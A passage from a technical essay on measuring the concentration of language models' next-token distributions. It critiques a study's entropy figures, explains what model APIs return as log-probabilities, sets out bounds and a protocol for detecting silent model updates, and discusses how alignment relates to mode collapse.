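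Missing logits would explain the pattern better. A program might reserve a row of memory for the logits at each position but fill only some of them, leaving zeros in the rest. Softmax turns a row of zeros into a uniform distribution, which has a score of exactly 0. If 63% of the rows were empty and the other 37% all had a score of 0.91, the mean would be 0.338 and the standard deviation 0.44. A score of 0.91 in Qwen's vocabulary is about 1.1 nats, or three effective choices, which is much closer to other measurements.

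Software settings can cause this kind of loss. Hryszko ran the models with llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary hardware, but doesn't say which interface collected the logits. One common Python interface, llama-cpp-python, returns logits for only the last token unless the user turns on "logits_all", which is off by default, according to its *API Reference*.

There is no direct evidence that this happened. It would contradict the paper's statement that full logits were recorded at every position, and it cannot have affected Mamba2, whose standard deviation of 0.15 is far below its limit of 0.47. Other faults, such as replacing invalid values with zeros, could produce a similar pattern. The 0.44 might also be mislabelled, although that would not explain the high entropies. A histogram of the scores at individual positions would show whether a large share of them are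 exactly 0.

### The Zipf baseline

Hryszko leaves open whether the floor merely reflects token frequencies in the training text. As a baseline, the paper proposes computing the score of a Zipf distribution over 150,000 tokens with an exponent of about 1.

In such a distribution, the nth most common token has probability 1/(nS), where S is the sum of 1/n over all the tokens. Its entropy is

H = log S + (1/S) Σ (log n)/n

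For 150,000 tokens, S is 12.50 and the sum of (log n)/n is 70.95. The entropy is therefore 2.53 + 5.68 = 8.20 nats. Dividing by log V, which is 11.92, gives a normalised entropy of 0.688 and a concentration score of 0.312.

The three main transformers' means over all prompts were between 0.313 and 0.318. These are close to the scores of a Zipf distribution, which are 0.310 with Llama's vocabulary size and 0.316 with Gemma's. Hryszko argues that a floor due only to training data would vary more between models trained on different texts. But any models that reproduced Zipf's law would have almost the same score, so the similarity of the three transformers is not evidence against a Zipf explanation.

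The main study's average score probably matches that of a Zipf distribution by coincidence, because it is an average of very different scores. A model that ignored context and gave every token its overall frequency would have the same score at every position, so its standard deviation would be 0. If its distributions varied somewhat but stayed Zipf-like, most scores would still lie between 0.2 and 0.8, but at most 19% of the measured scores can be in that range. The pilot models don't match the baseline either. They scored between 0.238 and 0.260, while a Zipf distribution has a score of 0.296 with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 0.310 with 128,000.

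### Temperature before or after the measurement

The paper is unclear about whether the scores describe the distribution before or after the temperature is applied. It says it examines raw logits before any sampling or decoding, and its formula has no temperature in it. But it also treats the transformers' stable scores as surprising because temperature should flatten the distributions, which suggests the scores were calculated after dividing the logits by the temperature.

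If they were, the transformer result is very strange, because for fixed logits a higher temperature always raises the entropy unless all the logits are equal. For example, the Zipf distribution's concentration score falls from 0.70 at a temperature of 0.7 to 0.31 at 1.0 and 0.11 at 1.3. The transformers' scores changed by less than 0.005 on meaningless prompts and rose by 1.2–2.6% on meaningful ones. Temperature also changes the text that the model reads back, but it would be surprising if this cancelled the direct effect in three different models.

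Missing logits would weaken the temperature effect but not remove it. A uniform distribution stays uniform at any temperature, so only the scores of the filled rows could change. If those rows were 37% of the total and their average score fell by 0.1, the overall mean would fall by 0.037, several times the largest change reported for meaningless prompts.

If the scores were calculated before the temperature was applied, temperature could affect them only by changing the generated text. The small changes in the transformers are then less surprising, but Mamba2's entropy rose from 2.2 to 6.1 nats as the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.3, which needs an explanation. The accumulating errors that Cao and colleagues describe could plausibly cause such a rise in a small base model.

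Hryszko suggests that attention, the mechanism transformers use to compare tokens, produces logits so concentrated that temperature has little effect. This conflicts with the reported means, since a distribution with 3,000 effective choices is not sharp. The explanation also assumes that temperature was applied before the scores were calculated. Computing the scores from the same saved logits, with and without temperature, could resolve whether it was.

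### Claims about architecture, language and the floor

The architecture comparison depends heavily on whether the transformer scores are right. If missing logits lowered those scores, and the remaining positions average 0.91, the transformers were more concentrated than Mamba2 rather than half as concentrated. That would fit better with the effect of alignment, since Yang and colleagues found that base models typically have two to five times the branching factor of aligned ones.

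Alignment could also explain part of the difference in temperature sensitivity. Yang and colleagues tested accuracy on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6 with p = 0.9, and then at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the Llama-3-70B base model, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its aligned version. Both are transformers, so a large response to sampling settings is not specific to state space models. A fair comparison would use base models of both architectures with similar sizes, training data and tokenisers.

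The evidence that language matters independently of tokenisation is also weak. Hryszko reports a rank correlation of 0.10 between the scores and the number of tokens per character, although the published table gives 0.20. With only five languages, neither figure rules out a substantial relationship. An exact test would reach the usual 5% significance level only if the two rankings matched perfectly or were exactly reversed.

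Hryszko also argues that English and Polish have the same tokeniser allocation, because they share Qwen's 104,969 Latin-script tokens. But each token covered less text in Polish, which needed 0.352 tokens per character, compared with 0.221 for English. If we take the scores at face value, English has 8.0 nats per token and Polish 7.1, but per character English has 1.8 and Polish 2.5. Polish is therefore more concentrated than English per token but less concentrated per character.

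Another figure in the language results cannot be right as labelled. The table lists an average of 1,996 different tokens per English generation, but each generation was only about 500 tokens long. The count may cover several texts together, in which case it isn't clear what the paper's comparison of vocabulary use between languages measures.

The paper also reports that scores drifted upwards during an experiment, by about 0.000015 per generation. Hryszko calls the drift small and suggests that changes in hardware state or numerical precision may have caused it. But over the 5,400 generations of a single model, it would add up to 0.08, twice the difference between meaningful and meaningless prompts. If the prompts ran in a fixed order, the drift could instead reflect differences between prompt categories. Shuffling the order, as Hryszko recommends for future work, would separate the two explanations.

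Even with better data, the idea of a floor would have a problem, because scores are averaged over about 500 generated tokens, and after the first few the model is predicting mostly from its own text. A prompt of nonsense syllables may lead to an ordinary story, and the later tokens of that story reveal little about how the model responds to nonsense. Measuring only the first distribution after each prompt would test this response more directly.

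Expressing the floor as a percentage also makes the effect of prompts look smaller than it is. The transformers' scores differ by 0.041 between meaningful and meaningless prompts, which in Qwen's vocabulary is 0.49 nats, or a factor of 1.63 in the effective number of choices. Mamba2's average score was 0.704 after empty prompts and 0.540 after random characters, a sixfold difference in the effective number of choices, although both kinds of prompt count as meaningless.

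Some of the rankings may still be correct. Code had the highest score of the four meaningful categories in all three main transformers and in Mamba2, which makes sense because code has a lot of fixed syntax. If the same share of logits was missing in every category, the absolute values and the comparison between architectures would change, but the order of the categories would not.

### What a prompt can make a model produce

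Hryszko writes that language models are "structurally incapable" of producing uniform distributions, even without meaningful input. Taken strictly, this is unsurprising, because a trained model is very unlikely to give every token exactly the same logit. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang and colleagues used prompt searches to test the separate question of whether a model can come close to a uniform distribution.

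The experiments searched for prompts that would make GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B produce a target next-token distribution, without changing the models' weights. A prompt was either five real tokens (a "hard" prompt) or five vectors fed to the model in place of tokens (a "soft" prompt), which need not correspond to any text. The search adjusted the prompt to reduce the KL divergence between the target and the model's distribution. The targets had entropies from 0 to log V, where V is the vocabulary size.

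Soft prompts came closer to nearly uniform targets than to many moderately uncertain ones, which is evidence against a fixed floor that applies to every possible input. This result doesn't show that ordinary text could have the same effect, because hard prompts generally left larger errors.

This finding does not explain the low scores of Hryszko's transformers, since neither readable text nor an empty prompt resembles a vector optimised to flatten the output. The experiment also dealt with individual next-token distributions, not the average over a long text.

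On Llama3.2-1B, errors were close to zero for low-entropy targets, but at moderate entropies the search often ended with a distribution flatter than the target. Models with random weights had the same difficulty, so it cannot be explained entirely by pretraining, which rewards models for predicting a single next token. Wang and colleagues suggest that the transformer design or the softmax may be responsible, but they do not establish the cause.

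The difficulty of reproducing a target distribution depended on more than its entropy. Distributions that Llama3.2-1B had produced after random token sequences were easier for it to reproduce than artificial targets of the same entropy, even with hard prompts. With soft prompts, they remained easier after the probabilities were shuffled among tokens, so part of the advantage came from the shape of the distribution. Distributions from other models were also easier than artificial ones. A limit on what a model can produce therefore cannot be stated only as a minimum concentration score.

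### Checks for a published score

A few checks would catch most of the problems described here:

- **Convert the mean to nats and effective choices, then read some of the text.** Thousands of choices per token should look like gibberish.
- **Compare the standard deviation with √(m(1 − m)).** If it is close to that limit, plot the scores at individual positions and count those that are exactly 0 or 1.
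- **Compare the mean entropy with the average surprisal of the sampled tokens.** Mudireddy and colleagues proved that they converge in long texts. Both must use the same distribution that the sampler used, after any temperature or truncation.
- **Test the code on known cases.** Equal logits should give a score of 0, and one logit far above the rest should give a score near 1. The saved logits for a short text should also match those from a second program running the same weights.
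- **State when the score was calculated.** It should be clear whether temperature and truncation came before or after.

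## Measuring a deployed model

Most software uses a language model through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns the model's text. The provider decides whether the API also returns probabilities, and may restrict the temperature and truncation settings. Two people can therefore measure the same model correctly but get different scores if they have access to different probabilities or settings.

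### Before or after the decoding settings

At each position, a score can describe the model's raw distribution, the distribution after temperature, or the distribution after both temperature and truncation. The table shows all three for the four-token example, with a temperature of 0.5 followed by top-p with p = 0.9. Lower temperature and truncation both concentrate the distribution, and the divisor is log 4 for all three scores.

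| Distribution | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.213 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After temperature | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.823 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| After temperature and top-p | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.361 | 0.639 |

Normalised entropy calculated from the model's raw next-token distribution is better for comparing models, because it doesn't depend on the sampling settings. Normalised entropy calculated after those settings are applied is better for predicting how varied the output will be.

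APIs that return token probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. OpenAI doesn't mention temperature in its definition of this field, but a test can show whether temperature affects the values. Applying temperature divides the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities by the temperature. If doubling the temperature halves the gap for the same prompt, the API reports the distribution after temperature is applied, and if the gap stays the same, it reports the distribution before temperature is applied.

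### System prompts, templates and hidden reasoning

The context from which the model predicts the next token also includes text that the user may not see. A system prompt gives instructions before the user's message, and a chat template adds markers that show where each message begins and ends. An instruction to answer in one word removes the choice between opening phrases. A score measured through an API may therefore not apply to the same provider's chat product, which can have a different system prompt.

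Hidden reasoning has a larger effect. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and the answer's probabilities depend on that reasoning. Suppose the reasoning leads to "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the model then assigns probability 1 to the answer it reached. The entropy over repeated answers would be log 2, or 0.693 nats, but log-probabilities for the visible text alone would give an entropy of 0 at the answer token in every response.

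### What the main APIs return

According to its reference, OpenAI's Chat Completions API can return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but may return fewer. These log-probabilities cover the visible message. The newer Responses API, described in OpenAI's *Create a model response*, also provides them for the output text, while reasoning tokens are available only in encrypted form.

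Recent models restrict access to log-probabilities further. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability requests and any temperature or top-p settings unless they turn reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that option.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. This compatibility layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性* in Anthropic's Chinese documentation. Claude 4.7 and newer models also reject temperatures below 1 and top-p values other than the default of 0.99. The layer lowers temperatures above 1 to 1.

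Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes log-probabilities for 1 to 20 alternatives per position on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Users report that some newer models don't return them. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one developer reported an error that log-probabilities were not supported for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another user, J_Kvt, reported getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

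| Models | Log-probabilities | Most tokens per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | 20 |
| Claude, through the compatibility layer | No | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, according to users | None |

Even documented features may not work for every model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 returned log-probabilities for the chosen token but gave a server error when they requested two or more alternatives. Researchers may want to test a model before planning a study around it.

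Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a request to every endpoint (one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Azure and Fireworks returned 5 per position, xAI returned 8, and the other providers that returned any gave 20. None returned the full distribution. Getting it generally requires running an open-weight model on one's own hardware.

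### Bounds on entropy from the top tokens

The most likely tokens don't determine the entropy, but they do limit it. Suppose an API returns the k highest probabilities, p₁ to p_k in descending order. Let r be the remaining probability and M = V − k the number of omitted tokens. The known tokens contribute

A = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over those k tokens.

As shown earlier, the omitted tokens contribute at most r log(M/r), when they share r equally. Their contribution is smallest when r lies on as few tokens as possible. No omitted token can be more likely than p_k, so this means giving p_k to as many of them as possible and any leftover probability to one more. When r is an exact multiple of p_k, the result is

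A + r log(1/p_k) ≤ H ≤ A + r log(M/r)

If r is not an exact multiple, the lower limit still holds but is slightly looser than it could be.

For example, suppose V = 200,000 and the top 20 tokens total 0.95, with the smallest at 0.002. The missing 0.05 could be spread over as few as 25 tokens at 0.002 each, or over all 199,980 omitted tokens. Its contribution is therefore between

0.05 × log(1/0.002) = 0.311 nats

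and

0.05 × log(199,980/0.05) = 0.760 nats

If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.116 and the other 17 have 0.002 each, these 20 tokens contribute 1.169 nats of entropy. The total entropy is between 1.48 and 1.93 nats, or 4.4 to 6.9 effective choices. The normalised entropy is between 0.121 and 0.158.

Two common shortcuts give values below this range:

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
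|---|---|---|
| Rescale the top 20 to sum to 1 | 1.18 | 0.097 |
| Treat the remainder as one token | 1.32 | 0.108 |
| Lower limit | 1.48 | 0.121 |
| Upper limit | 1.93 | 0.158 |

Rescaling the top 20 probabilities discards the least likely tokens, so, like truncation, it can't raise the entropy. Treating the omitted tokens as a single token includes the choice between the top 20 and everything else, but leaves out the choice among the omitted tokens. By Shannon's rule, the missing entropy is r times the entropy of the omitted tokens after rescaling, where r is their total probability.

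The gap between the limits depends mainly on r. If the top 20 tokens total 0.999 and the smallest has a probability of 0.0001, the missing tokens contribute between 0.009 and 0.019 nats. If the API in the earlier example returned only five tokens, r would be 0.08 and the total entropy could be as high as 2.16 nats. An unpublished vocabulary size matters less, since doubling V to 400,000 would add only 0.035 nats to the earlier example's upper limit with 20 tokens. Averaging the lower and upper limits separately over all positions in a text gives a range for its mean token entropy.

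Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used the single-token shortcut to measure how GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek respond to prompts such as "Flip a coin". They describe the shortcut as slightly underestimating the entropy. That is reasonable for the coin, because GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of nearly 1, but the underestimate can be large when many answers are likely. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, so a fair spin has an entropy of 3.64 nats. If each pocket were one token, the shortcut would give a fair model only 2.27 nats. GPT-4.1 scored higher than that, at 2.35 nats (3.39 bits), even though the answers it gave had a mean probability of 0.13 instead of 1/38 (about 0.026). The probability of the chosen answer therefore shows the bias much more clearly than this entropy estimate.

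High temperatures make the problem worse, because they give the omitted tokens more probability. In the example with V = 200,000, the omitted tokens have 5% of the probability at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5 they would have between 20% and 83%, depending on how the 5% was distributed.

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) recorded the 200 highest logits at each position while Llama 3.1 8B wrote creative texts at temperature 1.5. They intended to capture at least 95% of the probability, but the sampled token was outside those 200 at 88.4% of positions, so they captured only about 12% on average. An omitted token can't be more likely than the average captured one, so the mean entropy must have been at least 0.884 × log(200/0.116), or 6.6 nats. Rescaling the 200 captured probabilities to sum to 1 would give an entropy of at most 5.3 nats, which is too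 low. They also reported that the number of tokens needed for 95% of the probability rose from about 1 to about 131, but this counts only the captured tokens, so the true number is much higher.

OpenAI returns −9999 as the log-probability of a chosen token outside the top 20. Including one such value in a 1,000-token text would raise the average surprisal by about 10 nats. These tokens should be treated as missing and their number reported, although leaving them out makes the average too low.

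### Estimating entropy from repeated samples

When an API returns only text, asking the same question many times gives an estimate of the entropy of a short answer. An answer that appears n times in N samples has an estimated probability of n/N, and these probabilities go into the usual entropy formula. At most N different answers can appear, so the estimate can't exceed log N. With 100 samples, the limit is 4.61 nats, or a normalised entropy of 0.38 for V = 200,000. The concentration score therefore can't fall below 0.62, even if the model samples uniformly from its whole vocabulary.

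Like any entropy calculated from the frequencies in a small sample, the estimate is also too low on average. The table shows the average result for 100 samples of equally likely answers.

| Equally likely answers | True entropy (nats) | Average estimate from 100 samples (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 3.63 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.54 |

A standard adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (m − 1)/2N, where m is the number of different answers observed. It raises the average estimate to 3.84 nats for 50 answers, but only to about 5.0 for 1,000. No correction can reliably recover the probabilities of answers that never appeared. Reporting the number of different answers and the share of matching pairs is safer for distributions this flat.

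This method suits multiple-choice questions and one-word answers. If 100 long sampled texts are all different, the estimate is log 100 whether the model could have written a thousand texts or a billion. The method also gives no entropy for individual tokens later in a text, because the preceding words differ between samples.

Sampling measures the distribution after temperature and truncation are applied. For recent Claude models, that means temperature 1 and top-p with p = 0.99. With a reasoning model, the samples also include variation from the hidden reasoning, so sampling would correctly give about 0.69 nats for the yes-or-no model described earlier.

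### A protocol for monitoring

A provider can change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of providers' disclosures, points out that the model in use may then differ from the one described in compliance documents. The following procedure can detect changes in entropy:

1. Choose 20 to 50 prompts and never edit them. They should cover the intended uses and include both factual and open-ended questions.
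2. Fix the model version, system prompt, temperature, truncation, reasoning effort and maximum length. Save the settings with every response.
3. Collect a baseline over several days and at different times of day. Store each returned token and its log-probability as well as the entropy.
4. Repeat the measurement at regular intervals, with the same number of samples per prompt. A larger sample would raise a sampling-based estimate even if the model had not changed.
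5. Subtract each prompt's baseline mean from its new mean, average the differences, and calculate a confidence interval.
6. Send the same prompts to an open-weight model on your own hardware. If its results also shift, the measuring code is probably at fault.
7. Confirm any apparent change with a fresh set of samples.

Suppose two measurements each use the same 30 prompts with 20 responses per prompt, and the mean token entropy has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats between responses to the same prompt. The standard error of the average difference between the measurements is 0.2 × √(2/600), or 0.012 nats, so the 95% interval is about ±0.023 nats. Differences between prompts don't widen this interval, because both measurements use the same prompts.

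The fixed prompts also let testers compare results across several changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one set of ordinary prompts for every model for this reason. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead search each endpoint for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, a tiny change can then decide which token the model outputs. If two tokens are exactly tied and one logit rises by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.51 at temperature 1, but to 0.993 at temperature 0.01. The method doesn't need log-probabilities, and the researchers found suitable prompts for most of the endpoints they tested. But because it depends on a low temperature, it cannot be used in this form with Claude 4.7 or newer models.

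### What a shift can be attributed to

In a 2025 test of monitoring through log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the first output token. These values varied between requests even without any known change, partly because other users' requests in the same batch affect the calculation.

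To separate changes from this noise, they compared each token's average log-probability in one set of 24 responses with its average in the next. They reported a change only if the average absolute difference was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. They needed this high threshold because they monitored the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, and hourly tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 19,000 false alarms over that time.

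The method found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes involved open-weight models. In controlled tests on five small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which supports the claim that it is sensitive. However, no provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

Log-probabilities can change with little or no change in entropy. At one endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser. Measuring entropy alone would not have revealed this, which is one reason to store the tokens as well. The test can also detect changes that barely affect entropy, because it gives every recorded token equal weight. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to three in a million, its log-probability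 rises by 1.1 but the entropy barely changes.

A confirmed shift shows that the endpoint's output distribution has changed for those prompts and settings, but not why. The cause could be new weights, compression of the existing weights, a different system prompt, other hardware or a routing error. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) note that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks in 2025 and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. An entropy measurement could not have distinguished such a fault from a deliberate update.

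If a model's weights are public, an evaluator can also run them locally and compare the results with the endpoint's. If the local results match the old baseline but not the new measurements, the provider has changed something about how it serves the model, though the change could be in the system prompt or the software rather than the weights.

Finding no shift is weaker evidence than finding one. The 2025 study found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but a test of the first token after "x" could miss an update that affects only medical questions, or one that makes long answers shorter. Prompts taken from an application are more likely to reveal the changes that matter to its users.

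## Concentration and mode collapse

Mode collapse means that a model's repeated answers to a prompt fall into one or a few kinds. The concentration score is not a reliable measure of it. A model that always gives the same answer word for word scores 1 at every position, but a model that rewords a single answer in a million ways can score lower than one that uses a single token to choose among a thousand different answers, even though only the first has collapsed.

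### Three levels of narrowing

A model's output can narrow at the next token, in the set of answers to one prompt, or in the text it produces across many prompts. The concentration score measures only narrowing at the next token. Finding out how many kinds of answer a model gives to a prompt usually requires running that prompt repeatedly and sorting the answers by meaning.

Variety at one level doesn't guarantee variety at another. A model with one fixed answer to each question still produces varied text overall, because the questions differ. Another model might write a new story each time it is prompted but reuse the same few plots across prompts.

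### One joke or a thousand

Suppose two models each answer "Tell me a joke" with 100 tokens. Model A always tells the same joke, but at 20 positions it chooses evenly between two synonyms. Model B uses one token to choose evenly among 1,000 jokes. All other tokens are certain in both models, and V = 128,256.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Different jokes | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sum of entropies (nats) | 13.86 | 6.91 |
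| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.139 | 0.069 |
| Concentration score | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Branching factor | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Effective number of outputs | 1,048,576 | 1,000 |
| Chance that two samples tell the same joke | 100% | 0.1% |

Model B has a thousand times as many jokes as model A, yet it gets the higher concentration score. Adding up the entropies instead of averaging them gives the same ranking, because model A has over a million wordings of its only joke.

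Shannon's rule for successive choices splits the entropy of the whole text into the entropy of the choice of joke plus the average entropy of the wording given the joke. The sum is 0 + 13.86 nats for model A and 6.91 + 0 nats for model B. The token entropies give only this sum, but mode collapse concerns only the choice of joke.

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) apply the same split to mathematical problems, with solution strategies in place of jokes. They calculate the effective number of strategies as the exponential of the entropy over strategies, and define mode collapse as a substantial fall in that number during training. They count only solutions with a correct answer and valid reasoning, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied.

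For example, suppose a model solves a problem half the time, in one of four equally likely ways, and fails half the time, in one of 100 equally likely ways. The total entropy is

log 2 + ½ log 4 + ½ log 100 = 0.693 + 0.693 + 2.303 = 3.689 nats

If training removes all the failures and leaves the four solutions equally likely, the entropy falls by 62%, to log 4 (1.386 nats), even though the model has lost no correct strategies.

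Real models also tend to have higher entropy when they answer wrongly. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six reinforcement-learning methods and compared the models' right and wrong answers to the same questions. Mean token entropy was higher in the wrong answers in all 12 cases, and clearly higher in ten. Training that only shifts a model from wrong answers to right ones would therefore usually raise its concentration score.

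### Alignment and the branching factor

Despite the counterexample, the concentration score does rise with alignment training, which is widely associated with repetitive output. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor was two to five times lower in aligned models, which raises the score by 0.06 to 0.14 when V = 128,256. The difference is largest at the start of some outputs, where the branching factor was about 12 for base models (a score of 0.79) and 1.2 for aligned ones (0.98). Scores for the distributions before truncation would be somewhat lower.

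The researchers also compared alignment's effect on the branching factor with the effects of model size, model generation (Llama 2 or Llama 3), and the amount of information in the prompt. Alignment had by far the largest effect.

The alignment stage that reduces the branching factor most varies between models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. Preference training, most commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), then uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. For stories written by OLMo-2 7B, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13B version, the reductions were 14.9% from supervised fine-tuning and 25.6% from DPO.

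The branching factor of the story-writing models mentioned earlier fell from 4.05 to 2.17. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered it to 2.35, accounting for about 87% of the total fall in entropy. DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, each had the same further effect. Iterative DPO, which gathers new preferences as the model changes, avoided part of the reduction. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh preferences expose the model to answers that a fixed set would leave out, but they did not test this separately.

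They also tested the hypothesis that alignment narrows the output mostly by steering a model towards stock phrases such as "Sure", and that a base model is already fairly certain how to continue after such a phrase. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote the answers, but whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the smaller aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came early in an answer, and the branching factor then fell, quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on exam questions.

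The result fits the hypothesis, but it has other possible explanations. The aligned model supplied words where the base model was least certain, so any sensible word might have made the rest of the text more predictable. The branching factor also usually falls over the course of a text, even without substitutions. Having a second base model supply the words would test whether the aligned style matters.

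### Evidence that entropy and variety fall together

Yang and colleagues looked for a link between the branching factor and the consistency of repeated answers. They drew one answer at random for each science and mathematics question, repeated the draw many times, and measured how much accuracy varied between draws.

| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.3 |
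| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 36.4 |

Among models of the same size, those with a lower branching factor gave more consistent results. Accuracy can't explain the difference in consistency between the two Llama-3-70B models, because they scored almost the same under these sampling settings. The link is much weaker between models of different sizes. For example, the two DeepSeek models have the same branching factor, but the smaller one's accuracy varied almost twice as much.

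Entropy can also track variety within a single training run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through four runs with different incentives to keep entropy high. The rank correlation between entropy and the share of distinct five-word sequences in the answers averaged 0.88. This is strong evidence that entropy tracks variety in wording, but model A in the joke example would also produce many distinct sequences.

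Yang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the branching factor and a similar measure of distinct word sequences. The correlation was strongly positive for some models and tasks and strongly negative for others. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings from a training run, which compare versions of one model on the same prompts. A comparison across settings can mix texts of different lengths, and longer texts repeat more sequences.

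Researchers often compare the meanings of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that answers with higher entropy per token had embeddings that were further apart. This distance rose nearly three times as steeply with entropy in fine-tuned models as in base models. The same fall in entropy may therefore accompany a larger loss of variety in a fine-tuned model than in a base model.

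*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) measured whole responses and also found the broadest range in base models. But much of that range came from incorrect answers, especially in the base models, so part of the narrowing was an improvement.

### When all ten answers match

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured token entropy and repeated answers at three stages of one training chain: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained with supervised fine-tuning, and Zephyr-7B, which was then further trained with DPO. The models answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

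Liu measured token entropy on one greedily decoded answer per question, using the ten most probable tokens at each position with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. To measure the variety of answers, Liu sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped those that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters.

| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 1.175 | 1.055 | 0.776 |
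| Concentration score (V = 32,000) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mean number of groups among ten answers | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Questions with all ten answers in one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Liu concludes that token entropy and answer diversity diverge, because the model after DPO keeps 66% of the base model's token entropy while the diversity of its answers collapses. These figures are weak support for that. Both measures fell in this chain, and the mean number of groups fell less than token entropy did, to 86% of its original value. Also, 4.0% of 200 questions is only eight questions.

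The narrowing was much greater in Qwen3-14B. On the same 200 questions, the base model averaged 9.26 groups and the aligned model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the aligned one. But alignment does not always make answers much more alike. A version of Llama 3.1 8B aligned with a different recipe, Tulu 3, averaged 9.46 groups before alignment and 9.31 after.

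Liu's best evidence that token entropy and answer variety differ comes from a test of whether each could identify wrong answers. For 40% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, Qwen3-14B's ten answers all fell into a single group. The entropy over groups is zero for each of those questions, so it can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones any better than guessing. Token entropy did slightly better. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher token entropy than a randomly chosen right one 60.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That makes token entropy a poor error detector, but it shows that token entropy can differ between questions even when the variety of answers doesn't.

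Grouping answers by embeddings instead of characters raised the share of questions with a single group from 40% to 79%. On 322 questions, the answers formed several groups by characters but only one by embeddings. These answers apparently differed in wording but not in meaning, like model A's versions of its joke.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the difference between base and aligned models. Liu's rule merges two answers when their similarity reaches a threshold, so a higher threshold can split groups but never merge them. Yet the reported share of questions with a single group rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5, which is impossible under that rule. The share also depends on the limit on answer length. On 50 questions, it was 32% with a limit of 40 tokens but 8% with 200.

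Two embedding models disagreed about which questions had answers that formed a single group. On 50 questions answered by Mistral-7B-Instruct, one put all ten answers together for 78% of questions and the other for 92%, but the correlation between the numbers of groups they found was 0.033. Liu treats the low correlation as a sign of independent confirmation. It also means that neither embedding model is dependable for individual questions.

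### Meaning and wording after post-training

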